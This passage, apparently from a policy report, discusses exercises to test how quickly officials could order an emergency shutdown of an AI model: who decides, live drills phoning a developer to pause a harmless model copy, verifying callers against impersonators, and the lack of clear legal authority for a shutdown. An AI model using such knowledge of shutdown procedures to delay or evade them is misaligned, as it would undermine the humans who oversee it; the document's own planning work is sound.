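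| The officials who would brief the President and call foreign governments | How long a decision and a warning would take |

An exercise should test the judgement of whoever would make the decision in a real emergency, so a deputy can stand in for a senior official only if the deputy would make that decision.

The participants should also carry out some steps for real. The official could telephone the developer at night, using the number in the plan, and ask the engineer to pause a harmless copy of a model. Observers would time how long it took to find the right person, verify the caller's identity and stop the system. Verifying the caller is important because an attacker could otherwise impersonate an official and switch off a model.

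Establishing legal authority might cause the longest delay. Unless Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act or something like it, an American official who wanted to order a shutdown might have to rely on older powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, or ask for a voluntary one. An exercise that stalled at this point would reveal a legal gap that only Congress could close.
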